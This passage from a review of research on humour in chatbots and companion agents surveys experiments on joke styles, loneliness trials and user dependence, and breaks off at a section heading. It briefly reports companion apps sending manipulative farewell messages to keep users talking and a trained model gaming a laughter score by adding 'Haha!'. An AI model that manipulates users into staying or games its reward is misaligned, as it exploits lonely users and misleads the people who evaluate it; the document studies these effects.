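Time could also make an agent funnier. Dybala and colleagues planned a chatbot that would watch how a user reacted to each pun and gradually learn which kinds they liked, so its jokes would improve the longer they talked. Friends learn each other's tastes in a similar way, and much of what they laugh about depends on years of shared history. Humour could therefore plausibly wear out or improve with acquaintance. Heyselaar's account of a chatbot friend that people liked less with every conversation suggests that it wears out, but that chatbot could not have learned much about anyone in three weeks. A proper test would run joking and plain versions of the same agent for months and count how often people came back to each without a reminder.

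### Recent evidence from long conversations

A 2026 field study suggests why one measure of use is not enough. For *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. The number of sessions per day showed no trend, and people rated the agent's help slightly higher in the second week than in the first (5.14 compared with 4.94). But their messages got about 4.3 per cent shorter each day. Compounded over 13 days, that leaves them at a little over half their original length:

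(1 − 0.043)¹³ ≈ 0.56

A developer could interpret this as fading engagement or growing efficiency. The researchers lean towards efficiency, because people learned how the agent responded and adjusted what they told it. Humour could make the count even harder to interpret, since someone who gets on well with a joking companion might send shorter messages because they need to explain less, or longer ones because they are playing along.

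Some researchers now leave people out altogether. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a language model to be good-humoured while it worked through everyday tasks, such as sorting a supply closet, with a second model. Larson scored each conversation like this:

score = share of replies on topic × (1 − repetition) × (1 + ½ × predicted laughter) × format check

The format check is 1 if no reply contains certain formatting errors and 0 otherwise. The predicted laughter depends on how likely a third model is to begin its next reply with a laugh. At first, adding "Haha!" to a reply was enough to make a laugh much more likely, so Larson had to strip laughter from the text given to the third model.

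The final round of training raised the score from 0.65 to 0.74 and cut conversations that scored zero from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The laughter part of the score rose by only 0.009, short of the target of 0.015. So the model mostly learned to avoid bad conversations, and became at best slightly funnier. Larson calls the score "certified retention" but is clear that it doesn't measure whether users stay. Every conversation ran for its full ten turns because neither model could end the conversation early.

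Real chat logs have the opposite problem, because people can leave but nobody has controlled what the chatbot says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. A link between jokes and longer conversations in logs like these would be just as hard to interpret.

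Experiments can separate those explanations and test why people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines the messages that companion apps send when a user tries to say goodbye. The researchers used manipulative farewells in a controlled conversation to see whether they kept people talking after they had meant to leave. They also measured enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger, reasoning that the messages would be harder to call manipulative if people stayed because they were having fun. An experiment on humour would need the same measures to distinguish users who stay because they enjoy the jokes from those who stay to complain about them.

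## Which kinds of humour help, and which backfire?

Whether people enjoy or complain about a chatbot's jokes probably depends on the kind of joke, but most experiments so far have compared one joking agent with one that didn't joke. Dregger and colleagues made a finer comparison in October 2026, giving people chatbots with three styles of humour and two kinds of chatbot without any.

### Five versions of a film chatbot

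The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, asked people in German which genres, periods, actors and directors they liked, and then recommended films. The three joking versions had prompts that described an affiliative, an aggressive or a self-defeating style of humour. A fourth version had instructions to be serious, and the control version had no instructions about personality.

The researchers excluded 45 of the 217 participants for exchanging fewer than five messages with the chatbot or finishing in under 12 minutes. This could have removed people who gave up because the chatbot irritated them, although the aggressive version still had the largest group afterwards.

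The prompts mostly produced the intended styles of humour. People rated the aggressive chatbot 4.00 for aggressive humour and none of the others above 2.29. They had more trouble telling self-defeating and affiliative humour apart. The chatbot that made fun of itself scored 3.49 for self-defeating humour and 3.47 for affiliative humour, higher than the affiliative chatbot's own 3.04, so users seem to have taken its jokes as friendly too.

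| Version | People | Sense of humour | Satisfaction | Standardised difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ordinary GPT-4o) | 31 | 2.48 | 3.68 | – |
| Serious | 35 | 2.65 | 3.69 | 0.0 |
| Affiliative | 34 | 3.25 | 3.51 | −0.2 |
| Self-defeating | 33 | 3.41 | not reported | – |
| Aggressive | 39 | 3.34 | 2.77 | −1.1 |

Aggressive humour clearly backfired. A random user of the ordinary chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the aggressive one about 78 times in 100 (a difference of −1.1). People also felt less social presence with the aggressive chatbot than with the affiliative one (2.50 versus 3.17).

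The chatbot that made friendly (affiliative) jokes scored slightly below the ordinary one on satisfaction, but the gap is small enough to be chance. With 65 people across the two groups, the plausible range for the true difference runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so friendly jokes could have lowered satisfaction moderately or raised it a little. The self-defeating version did not differ significantly from any other. Enjoyment did not differ significantly among the five versions either, though the p-value of 0.09 leaves some room for doubt.

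Dregger and colleagues conclude that affiliative humour tends to raise both satisfaction and social presence. Their figures support this only in comparison with the aggressive chatbot, which is easy to outperform.

### What a joke adds to a fluent chatbot

Earlier researchers could more easily show that jokes improved a chatbot, because the chatbots they started with gave weak replies. The plain Hokkaido chatbot, for example, told a user that food tastes good. GPT-4o answers sensibly and politely without being told to, so a joke has to improve a conversation that is already going well.

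People gave the control chatbot the lowest score for sense of humour and noticed the difference when a prompt told the model to joke, but they were no more satisfied with the chatbots that joked.

Another experiment by Dregger and colleagues suggests that this isn't limited to humour. Eighty-eight people watched a video of a chatbot helping a customer return a parcel. The researchers wrote versions with high, medium and low levels of service and compared them with GPT-4o's own replies. The high-service version did not score significantly better than GPT-4o on any rating of the user's experience, while the low-service version scored far worse on all of them. Willingness to use the chatbot in future averaged 3.41 out of 5 for high service, 3.51 for GPT-4o and 1.82 for low service. When a model is already this polite, a personality prompt can do little to improve the chatbot but can easily make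 it worse.

Film recommendation may also be a poor test of whether humour helps, because users will judge the chatbot mostly on the films it recommends. Their satisfaction might depend more on jokes if the chatbot offered nothing else.

Dregger and colleagues write that the chatbot in the experiment put a humorous remark into nearly every reply, because prompts tend to make it overdo whatever trait they describe. They left the ability to judge when a joke is appropriate out of their model of personality because they consider it a skill, not a trait. That is a reasonable way to define personality, but it means the result applies to a chatbot that jokes without judging whether the moment is right. A chatbot that made one good joke in ten replies might do better.

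### Jokes at the agent's own expense

The film chatbot's users had trouble telling self-mockery from friendly humour, but people who taught an agent about rocks could tell them apart. In Ceha and colleagues' experiment, the friendly version of the agent, Sigma, told riddles such as "What's a rock's worst enemy? Paper", while the self-defeating version made remarks like "When you're a computer but can't learn things by yourself haha". The researchers analysed data from 53 of the 58 participants, with 17 or 18 in each group.

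People were told to stop teaching after 40 minutes but had to end the session themselves. Those with the friendly Sigma continued for significantly longer than the others. This is one of the few results on humour based on what people did, and it favours the jokes. But per minute, people with the friendly Sigma used the button for comparing two rocks less often than those with the plain Sigma, and that button required more thought than most. They may have spent some of the extra time on banter.

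Friendly jokes increased only one of the several kinds of motivation the questionnaire measured, *external regulation*, which normally means doing something for a reward or another outside reason. The researchers interpret the outside reason as Sigma itself, because people felt a connection to it. That is possible, but everyone was also getting a $15 gift card. The gain was significant compared with the self-defeating Sigma, but not compared with the plain one (p = 0.08). Friendly jokes didn't increase people's interest in the task for its own sake, how likeable they found Sigma or how much they learned about rocks.

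People with the self-defeating Sigma worked harder in one respect, more often typing an explanation in their own words when they could have picked a sentence from an article. But they corrected and quizzed Sigma less often, enjoyed teaching it less, and were more likely to pick a sad face to describe it. One said that the jokes "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job". A pupil's repeated jokes about being stupid also reflect on the teacher, even if unintended. Four others in the group liked the self-mockery, though.

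An agent can joke about itself rather than the user's work. In *Not Human, Funnier*, 32 people watched two AI comedians perform online. The researchers wrote a long prompt for one of them after interviewing five people with experience of comedy, including three stand-up comedians, and studying videos of successful routines. The prompt set a structure for each joke, a limit of 45 seconds and pauses for laughter, and included an instruction to joke about being a machine. One line was "My version of sleep is defrag and reboot" (defragging tidies a hard disk). The other comedian had a short prompt to host a talk show with jokes, and produced routines about grocery shopping that sounded familiar to the audience.

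People found the machine comedian funnier (a standardised difference of about 0.8) and warmer (about 0.7). They also liked it slightly more, but that difference was not statistically significant. Several said they had rarely heard a machine talk about itself. The jokes failed when the comedian grumbled about being overused or badly treated, which one participant called "just complaining".

These results are less solid than they look. The researchers tested 15 ratings, so some could have come out significant by chance. They corrected for this, but counted only the eight tests that were already significant. Correcting for all 15 raises the adjusted p-value for the funniness rating from 0.03 to about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The winning comedian also had a far more elaborate prompt, so its jokes may have been better for reasons unrelated to their subject.

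Still, the audience's comments fit what happened with Sigma. The comedian joked about a machine's strange life to people who weren't relying on that machine for anything, whereas Sigma joked about failing at what its teacher was trying to achieve.

### After a mistake

Designers often suggest that an agent should joke when it gets something wrong, to relieve the annoyance and make the failure look human. Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy during Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants*, expecting people to prefer the jokes.

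Thirty people, mostly computer science students in Denmark, asked an Amazon Alexa speaker to play songs and podcasts while a researcher secretly controlled its answers. Each person tried five assistants, one for each of the four humour styles and a neutral one, and made four requests to each. For two of the four, the assistant claimed not to have understood and asked the person to repeat the request. The joking assistants added a joke in their own style. The repeated request always worked.

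| Assistant | Likeability (out of 5) | Intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Neutral | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Self-enhancing | 3.89 | 3.53 |
| Self-defeating | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Aggressive | 2.76 | 2.99 |

People rated the neutral assistant's handling of the error 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the aggressive assistant and 2.95 for the self-defeating one. Both differences from neutral are large (standardised differences of about 0.9 and 1.3). The affiliative and self-enhancing assistants did not differ significantly from the neutral one on this question.

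Self-defeating humour did worst at repairing the conversation, and people also thought the assistant that used it was less intelligent than the neutral, affiliative and self-enhancing ones. That makes sense if the user has just asked for a song and not got it, because an assistant that jokes about its own incompetence is agreeing with the user's complaint.

Nineteen of the 30 participants voted the aggressive assistant the funniest, but it was also the least likeable. One participant enjoyed it because "it mocks you". Thirteen participants said they would be most likely to use the neutral assistant in future, and 11 chose the affiliative one.

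The friendly assistant may also have seemed less intelligent than the neutral one. Its intelligence rating was 0.41 lower, though the difference was not significant. However, the statistics that Clausen and colleagues report match an analysis that treats the 150 sets of ratings as if they came from 150 different people. That usually makes a real difference harder to detect, because it doesn't compare each person's ratings of the different assistants.

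The length of the replies is another possible explanation. The joking assistants talked more than the neutral one, even when they had understood the request, and several people complained about it. One praised the neutral assistant for its quick responses, and another thought an assistant "should just do what she is told". Shorter jokes might have bothered them less.

Self-deprecating jokes can also backfire when a company has let a customer down. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* reports two studies in which such messages made customers uncomfortable. Customers were then less willing to forgive the company or return to it, and the effect was stronger when the joke seemed less harmless. The messages came from companies, not chatbots, but the result may also apply to customer service chatbots because they speak for companies.

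A robot's laughter did only a little better. In the 2016 experiment reported in *Robot humor*, Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues had 22 people in Austria watch a NAO robot insult a cat-faced robot called iCat, walk off and fall over. In different versions, NAO laughed at itself, iCat laughed at NAO, both laughed or neither did.

| Who laughed | iCat's likeability | NAO's likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.07 | 2.00 |
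| iCat, at NAO | 3.90 | 2.11 |
| NAO, at itself | 3.89 | 2.26 |
| Both | 3.64 | 2.35 |

The gap between the robots' ratings shrank significantly, from 2.07 points when neither laughed to 1.29 when both did, but neither robot's own rating changed significantly. On average, people preferred iCat in every version, including those where it gloated, although according to the abstract they liked the robot with the positive form of humour more than its gloating partner. NAO had been so unpleasant beforehand that laughing at itself could hardly make up for it. People probably also cared less about a robot's fall, which didn't affect them, than they would about an error that did.

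Whether a joke is welcome may depend on how serious the error is, as it did in the robot study that Ushijima's team cited. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) proposes an experiment to test this directly. People will work with a simulated warehouse robot that makes a small or a serious error and then apologises plainly or with humour, and the researchers will measure how far trust recovers. They expect humour to help after small errors, and to help less or do harm after serious ones. By October 2026 they had published only the plan.

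### What a failed joke costs

A joke that falls flat could make people less willing to take an agent's advice. People who found the Moon adviser Bradley unfunny were less likely to follow his suggestions, though Khooshabeh and colleagues could not show that the jokes were the reason. If they were, failed jokes could do more harm from a health coach than from a film chatbot, because ignoring health advice can have more serious consequences.

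The cost of failed jokes can cancel the benefit of successful ones even if most people enjoy them. Suppose that the recipe chatbot jokes with 100 users. Sixty find it funny and rate the chatbot 0.3 points higher than they would have otherwise, and the other 40 find it tiresome and rate it 0.6 points lower. The average change is

(60 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.6) / 100 = −0.06

With these numbers, the chatbot would need to amuse two thirds of its users just to break even.

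The film chatbot's affiliative jokes may have pleased some people and annoyed others. Satisfaction varied more among people who got the jokes (a standard deviation of 1.02) than among those who used the ordinary chatbot (0.78), although a difference this size could also be chance. Satisfaction with the repair also varied more for the aggressive voice assistant (a standard deviation of 1.31) than for the neutral one (0.90).

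A failed joke doesn't always do much harm. Morkes's unfunny jokes didn't worsen anyone's mood, presumably because they were inoffensive. But a failed insult is still an insult, and a lonely or distressed user could take it much harder than the volunteers in these experiments did. Aggressive humour is therefore a poor choice for most agents, even though it can get the biggest laughs.

Joking too often can also put people off. Sigma joked after most exchanges, and when the researchers asked what people would change about it, six of the 18 with the friendly version wanted fewer jokes, calling them tiresome, distracting or a waste of time. People with the self-defeating version complained less about how often it joked and more about its character, wishing it were more confident or kinder to itself. Too much self-mockery seems to make people think something is wrong with the agent.

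### Whose sense of humour?

One possible remedy is to match the jokes to the user. People tend to like others who resemble them, so someone who teases their friends might enjoy a chatbot that teases. Clausen and colleagues gave their 30 participants Martin's humour questionnaire to test this. Twenty-two scored highest for affiliative humour, six for self-enhancing humour and two equally for both. The test was inadequate because nobody scored highest for aggressive or self-defeating humour, so nobody could be matched with the assistants that used those styles. Most of the group still voted the aggressive assistant the funniest, which shows that people can be amused by a style that isn't mainly their own.

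Ceha and colleagues found more signs that it helps when an agent's humour matches the user's. People who tend to put themselves down felt more capable of teaching the self-defeating Sigma, though this just missed significance (p = 0.06). People with a strong self-enhancing style, who keep a light view of their own troubles, felt less capable of teaching it. The more affiliative people were, the more often they took on the more demanding task of comparing rocks for the friendly Sigma.

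But some results go against the idea of matching. People with a strong aggressive humour style also compared rocks more often for the friendly Sigma, and they checked the self-defeating Sigma's knowledge more than other people did. The researchers explain each result separately, one by empathy and another by low self-esteem. With four styles, two joking versions, more than a dozen measures and about 18 people in each group, some patterns would appear by chance. A developer would need to see these results replicated in a new sample before designing around them.

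If people with an aggressive humour style really do respond that way, some users might be better suited to a chatbot whose style differs from their own, and copying a sarcastic user's style would be a mistake.

Personality hasn't clearly predicted who likes robot humour either. In the experiment with NAO and iCat, Mirnig and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the two robots with their age and three personality traits. More neurotic people liked NAO better when neither robot laughed, and more open people liked iCat less when both did. (The abstract reverses the result for openness.) But with four characteristics and eight ratings, the researchers had 32 correlations, and the two they found significant are close to the 1.6 expected by chance at the 0.05 level.

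In the film experiment, people who tend to see human qualities in machines gave the chatbot slightly higher scores for humour. Dregger and colleagues warn that few of their participants had a strong tendency to do this, so the link might be stronger among people who do.

Culture probably matters, but none of these experiments compared users from different countries. Clausen and colleagues suggest that their participants enjoyed the aggressive assistant because Danish humour is known for sarcasm. The group would have ranked about sixth for aggressive humour in a survey of 28 countries, but that survey included no Scandinavian country, and 30 students can't represent Denmark. The participants still found the aggressive assistant the least likeable, so if Danes are unusually fond of sarcasm, users elsewhere might like it even less.

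Some of the Danish students suggested something simpler than matching. One wanted to choose between personalities, another wanted a mixture of the neutral and affiliative assistants, and a third thought it would be nice to be able to turn the humour off. With a setting like that, developers would not have to guess a user's taste from a questionnaire, and people who enjoy the jokes could still turn them off when they are not in the mood.

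## Can a joking agent become a companion?

Nine of the 13 Hokkaido students said they would pick the joking chatbot as a friend after a conversation of ten or fifteen turns. One enjoyable conversation may be fairly easy for an agent to provide, since people in the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled reported about as much satisfaction and rapport with agents as with human partners of equal ability. A companion also has to be worth coming back to for months.

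Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social contact people have and the contact they want. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite research suggesting that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot. Users also have to feel heard, that is, to believe that someone has understood what they said and received it with attention, empathy and respect.

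Humour could help an agent become a companion if it draws on earlier conversations with the user. Suppose the recipe chatbot's user once baked a loaf so flat that they both called it "the cracker". A month later the user burns a cake, and the chatbot asks whether it was for the cracker's birthday. The joke wouldn't be funny to anyone else, but it shows the user that the chatbot remembered the loaf. Teasing depends even more on shared history, because the teaser has to know which subjects are sore. A joke from a stock list is the same for every user, so it can't show anyone that the agent was listening.

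An agent therefore can't keep up a running joke unless its memory stores jokes. One companion system in the research below had a language model summarise what it had learned about the user after every ten messages, in at most 200 words, dropping the least relevant details when the summary ran over. Such a summary would record that someone worries about work, but a running joke might well be the first detail dropped.

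### Fifteen minutes, then a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested whether a companion system relieves loneliness. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with a companion called Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
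|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the human did, with standardised differences of 0.25 and 0.24. The human was a stranger paid to chat, so this was a weak test against human company. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people.

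They then had 314 people talk to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only filled in the loneliness questionnaire each day. On average, loneliness was 5.9 points lower after a conversation than before it. The researchers conclude that the companion consistently reduces loneliness over a week.

Their figures suggest a more modest conclusion. The questionnaire group also became less lonely, by 1.42 points a day, perhaps because a daily question about how they felt seemed caring. In the companion group, loneliness after the conversations fell by 0.92 points a day, and loneliness before them fell by a further 0.43:

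0.92 + 0.43 = 1.35 points a day

That is almost the same decline as in the group without a companion. Jessie seems to have cheered people up for a while each day, but not to have made them less lonely when they returned the next day.

A further experiment with 1,381 people compared Jessie with two other chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4. One was a general assistant told to be formal and avoid emotional responses. The other could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

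| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 70.6 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited assistant | −0.5 (a slight rise) | 11.5 |

In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for much more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. People answered the questions about feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, so a generally good mood could have improved both scores. The comparison was also weak, since few people would expect comfort from a program instructed to be formal.

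De Freitas and colleagues neither varied nor measured humour. They instructed the chatbot, Jessie, to be talkative and creative in the first experiment, and caring and friendly in the later ones. Jessie may have made jokes, but the researchers did not count them. The closest measure was a rating of how entertained people felt, but people can also be entertained by a story that isn't funny.

The same team also searched App Store reviews of companion apps for mentions of loneliness and, using a list of 164 phrases, of feeling heard and understood. Of the 14,440 reviews of Replika, a popular app, 19.5 per cent mentioned loneliness, and 22 per cent of those also mentioned feeling heard. A similar search for phrases about jokes and laughter would show whether users value playfulness in a companion, though not whether it makes them less lonely.

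### Three or four weeks

In a longer trial with a stronger comparison, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 people who finished did their task on more than six days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about belonging and relationships) or in how they thought their task had affected their relationships. With about 78 people per group, the trial could have missed a small effect.

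After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to than the word-game group did, averaging 1.95 out of 5 on day 7 against 1.46. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. A stronger wish for company could send people back to their friends or back to the app, and this trial can't show which.

The more human qualities people saw in Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the separate social health questionnaire did not rise in the same way. Shin's customer-service experiments found that joking can make a chatbot seem more human, so jokes might convince users that a companion is good for them without improving their social health much.

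The participants talked to Replika however they liked, so any jokes were incidental. The researchers collected chat logs from people who agreed to share them, and could at least use those logs to count how often users and Replika joked.

In the largest trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The nine groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a formal voice or a lively voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

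Loneliness fell by 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4. The total fall over four weeks, 0.08 points, is about a tenth of the spread between people (0.77). Contact with friends and family also fell by 0.02 points a week, on a scale from 0 to 5. Both changes were statistically significant, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the final results.

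People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were doing on these measures at the start. The chatbot may have caused this, or people may have talked to it more because their month was going badly.

Comparing the two voices is the closest these trials come to testing playfulness. The lively voice had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings and to reflect the user's. The formal voice had instructions to stay composed and control its emotions.

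| Version | Minutes a day | Loneliness compared with text | Emotional dependence compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – |
| Formal voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Lively voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

People talked to the lively voice for about half a minute longer each day and made more small talk with it, but they were no less lonely than people with the formal voice. Heavy users of the formal voice had less human contact and more compulsive use than heavy users of text, so a little personality may offer some protection. However, according to software that checked the replies, the lively voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14 per cent of messages, compared with 3 per cent for text. A joking companion could easily make the same mistake.

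The lively instructions changed several traits at once and included nothing about jokes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the effects of tone, expressiveness and personality. They also found that people who came to see the chatbot as a friend met other people less and depended on the chatbot more. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for a companion system, which is meant to offer friendship.

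### A person on the other end

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a trial of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

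This can be reconciled with the results from the week with Jessie, because Jessie's clear benefit came in the minutes after a conversation, while the student trial measured change over two weeks. A fellow student is also someone you might later sit next to in a lecture.

Fortune (2026) quotes Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist, who argues that a chatbot can't give people the sense of "being known by another person". The experiment with Jessie is a partial test of this, because De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that they were chatting with a human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 who believed it, compared with 6.8 among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. This fits Epley's argument, but the group was small, lonelier to begin with and limited to people who believed the deception. If knowing that a companion is a chatbot does limit the benefit, better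 jokes may not raise it much.

The evidence over longer periods is less encouraging, though also less rigorous. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes two surveys of Character.AI users, about a year apart. People who kept using the app for companionship had lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose for themselves whether to keep using the app, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it.

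Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back. Most had been using ChatGPT for practical work. Without it, they asked other people for help, and some of the benefit probably came from those conversations. A funny companion could increase loneliness if people spend extra time with it that they would otherwise have spent with a friend.

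None of these trials attributes a change in loneliness to humour. The best-supported explanation for the short-term relief is that people feel heard, which depends mostly on attention and empathy. Talking about oneself is a weaker explanation, because text users in the ChatGPT trial disclosed more than voice users but were slightly lonelier for the same amount of use. Humour might help by showing that the agent has paid attention, as the cracker joke would, but a joke at the wrong moment can suggest that it hasn't.

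### ElliQ

ElliQ is a tabletop robot for older people who live alone, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks a little like a lamp, and its upper part lights up and turns towards the person it is talking to. It offers music, video calls, games and health reminders, and it starts conversations several times a day. WAMC (2023) reports that it also remembers what people tell it and tells a few jokes, mostly about being a robot. Such jokes are promising, since audiences found an AI comedian funnier when it joked about being a machine.

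New York's Office for the Aging gives the robots to isolated older residents. Hoodline (2026) reports that by March 2026 the state had placed about 750 of the roughly 900 it had bought, and that active users interacted with theirs about 37 times a day, for 23 minutes in total. That averages 37 seconds per interaction, long enough for a reminder or a quick joke. Their robots are evidently being used, unlike many research prototypes.

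The state's best-known result, a "95% reduction in loneliness", is the share of users who called the robot helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being, as The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) makes clear. It doesn't measure how much loneliness fell, and someone who felt only slightly better could count towards it. *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) was still repeating the misleading version in February 2026.

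Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report that the 95 per cent came from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so anyone who gave up on it sooner would not be counted. Some of the researchers work for Intuition Robotics, but the team acknowledges the data's weaknesses and calls for randomised trials.

They also describe a broader survey, in which 80 per cent of 173 users agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there. The researchers had approached 278 people, and those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. Even if none of the others felt any less lonely, about half of the 278 did:

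0.80 × 173 / 278 ≈ 0.50

That would still be a good result for a robot, if people's answers were accurate. But ElliQ asked the questions itself, and people who have lived with a talking robot for months seem likely to show it the kind of politeness the Stanford group tested. The survey also had no comparison group.

Users mention the laughter, and Small's article is headlined "She makes me laugh." But nobody has compared ElliQ with a version that doesn't joke, so the effect of the jokes can't be separated from that of the reminders, the music or having a device in the kitchen that says good morning. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) reports that three quarters of interactions concern social, physical or mental well-being, but that category is broad enough to include almost anything.

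Some users were surprised or annoyed that ElliQ kept starting conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* adds that older people in other studies found such robots too talkative, intrusive or patronising. An unrequested joke carries the same risk and is harder to get away from at home.

Controlled studies of other robots are small, and their results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression fell significantly more in that half. In interviews, participants credited the robot's presence and company, a restored daily routine and more confidence in managing their lives. The review doesn't list humour among their reasons. Fifteen people who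 spent time with the companion robot LOVOT also became less lonely, but that study had no control group. Some users of the robot Hyodol reported less loneliness and depression, but the changes weren't statistically significant.

### A trial of the jokes themselves

To find out whether humour makes a companion better company, researchers would have to compare joking and plain versions for months, matching them in memory, warmth and length of reply. If a user's loaf came out flat last week, the plain version would ask how the new one turned out, and the joking version would ask whether it was another cracker. Any difference between the groups would then come from the joking rather than the memory.

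A third group should have no companion. Without it, the trial could show that the joking version is better than the plain one, but not whether it is better than having no companion. A fourth group that texted another person every day would also be useful, since this worked in the student trial.

Researchers should measure loneliness at varying times of day, because ratings taken straight after a chat mostly reflect a passing lift in mood. They should also count how often participants see or hear from friends and relatives before the trial, during it and some weeks after the companion is removed. They should record how often participants visit the companion without the reminders and bonuses given in the Replika trial. People outside the trial should check that the jokes are funny.

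The amount of humour matters as well as its presence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials that varied a different trait, how strongly a model seeks a relationship with the user. A *steering vector* is a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait, and researchers can add more or less of it while the model writes:

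new state = old state + λ × vector

Raising λ strengthens the trait, and a negative λ pushes the model in the opposite direction. A vector for humour would let researchers compare occasional joking with constant joking, but it would be hard to find one that doesn't also make the model friendlier.

Such a trial would have to be large. The companion version of Jessie beat the formal assistant by a standardised difference of 0.38 straight after a chat, and jokes alone would presumably add less than a whole caring personality. Suppose they add 0.2. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, each group needs about

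2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people

Measuring people's loneliness at the start reduces the number a trial needs, because it predicts much of how lonely they will be at the end. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the trial needs about half as many people, or 200 per group. But only 39 per cent of the people who enrolled in the four-week ChatGPT trial were included in its results. With similar losses, researchers would have to recruit roughly 500 people per group. If the true effect is 0.1, they would have to recruit four times as many.

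University researchers would struggle to pay for that. Companies could do it far more cheaply, since Replika had about 2.5 million active users in 2024 and Intuition Robotics already updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks. But they would have to be willing to publish the results even if the jokes increased use and reduced people's contact with friends.

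## What are the concerns about lonely users?

Critics of companion systems worry most about people who are already lonely, who may gain the most from the company but have nobody around to notice if it harms them. *Psychological insights into the research and practice of embodied conversational agents* (2023) covers 315 review articles on conversational agents and social robots, and lists psychological attachment among nine ethical issues that researchers discuss. It also reports a shortage of high-quality comparative studies, so the arguments often go beyond the evidence. Few researchers have studied what jokes add to the risks, so readers mostly have to infer this from experiments on other things.

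### Dependence

Someone whose only daily conversation is with an app depends on a firm that can change the app overnight, and has less company to fall back on than someone with several friends. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites earlier research in which users described something like grief after Replika's developers removed its erotic roleplay. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, heavier users were also more dependent by the end, though heavy use may not have been the cause.

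Depending on something isn't harmful in itself, and many people rely on a dog or a favourite radio presenter without anyone trying to stop them. The worry is more serious when the thing they rely on makes them lose sleep or money, or can disappear without warning. The Replika episode is decent evidence that a companion's personality can disappear this way.

Humour probably makes a companion harder to replace. Any recipe chatbot can explain why a loaf didn't rise, but only the one the user has joked with has the joke about the cracker in its memory. The shared joke makes that chatbot better company, but it also gives the user more to lose. This is an inference, since the loneliness trials didn't measure shared jokes.

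### Less time with other people

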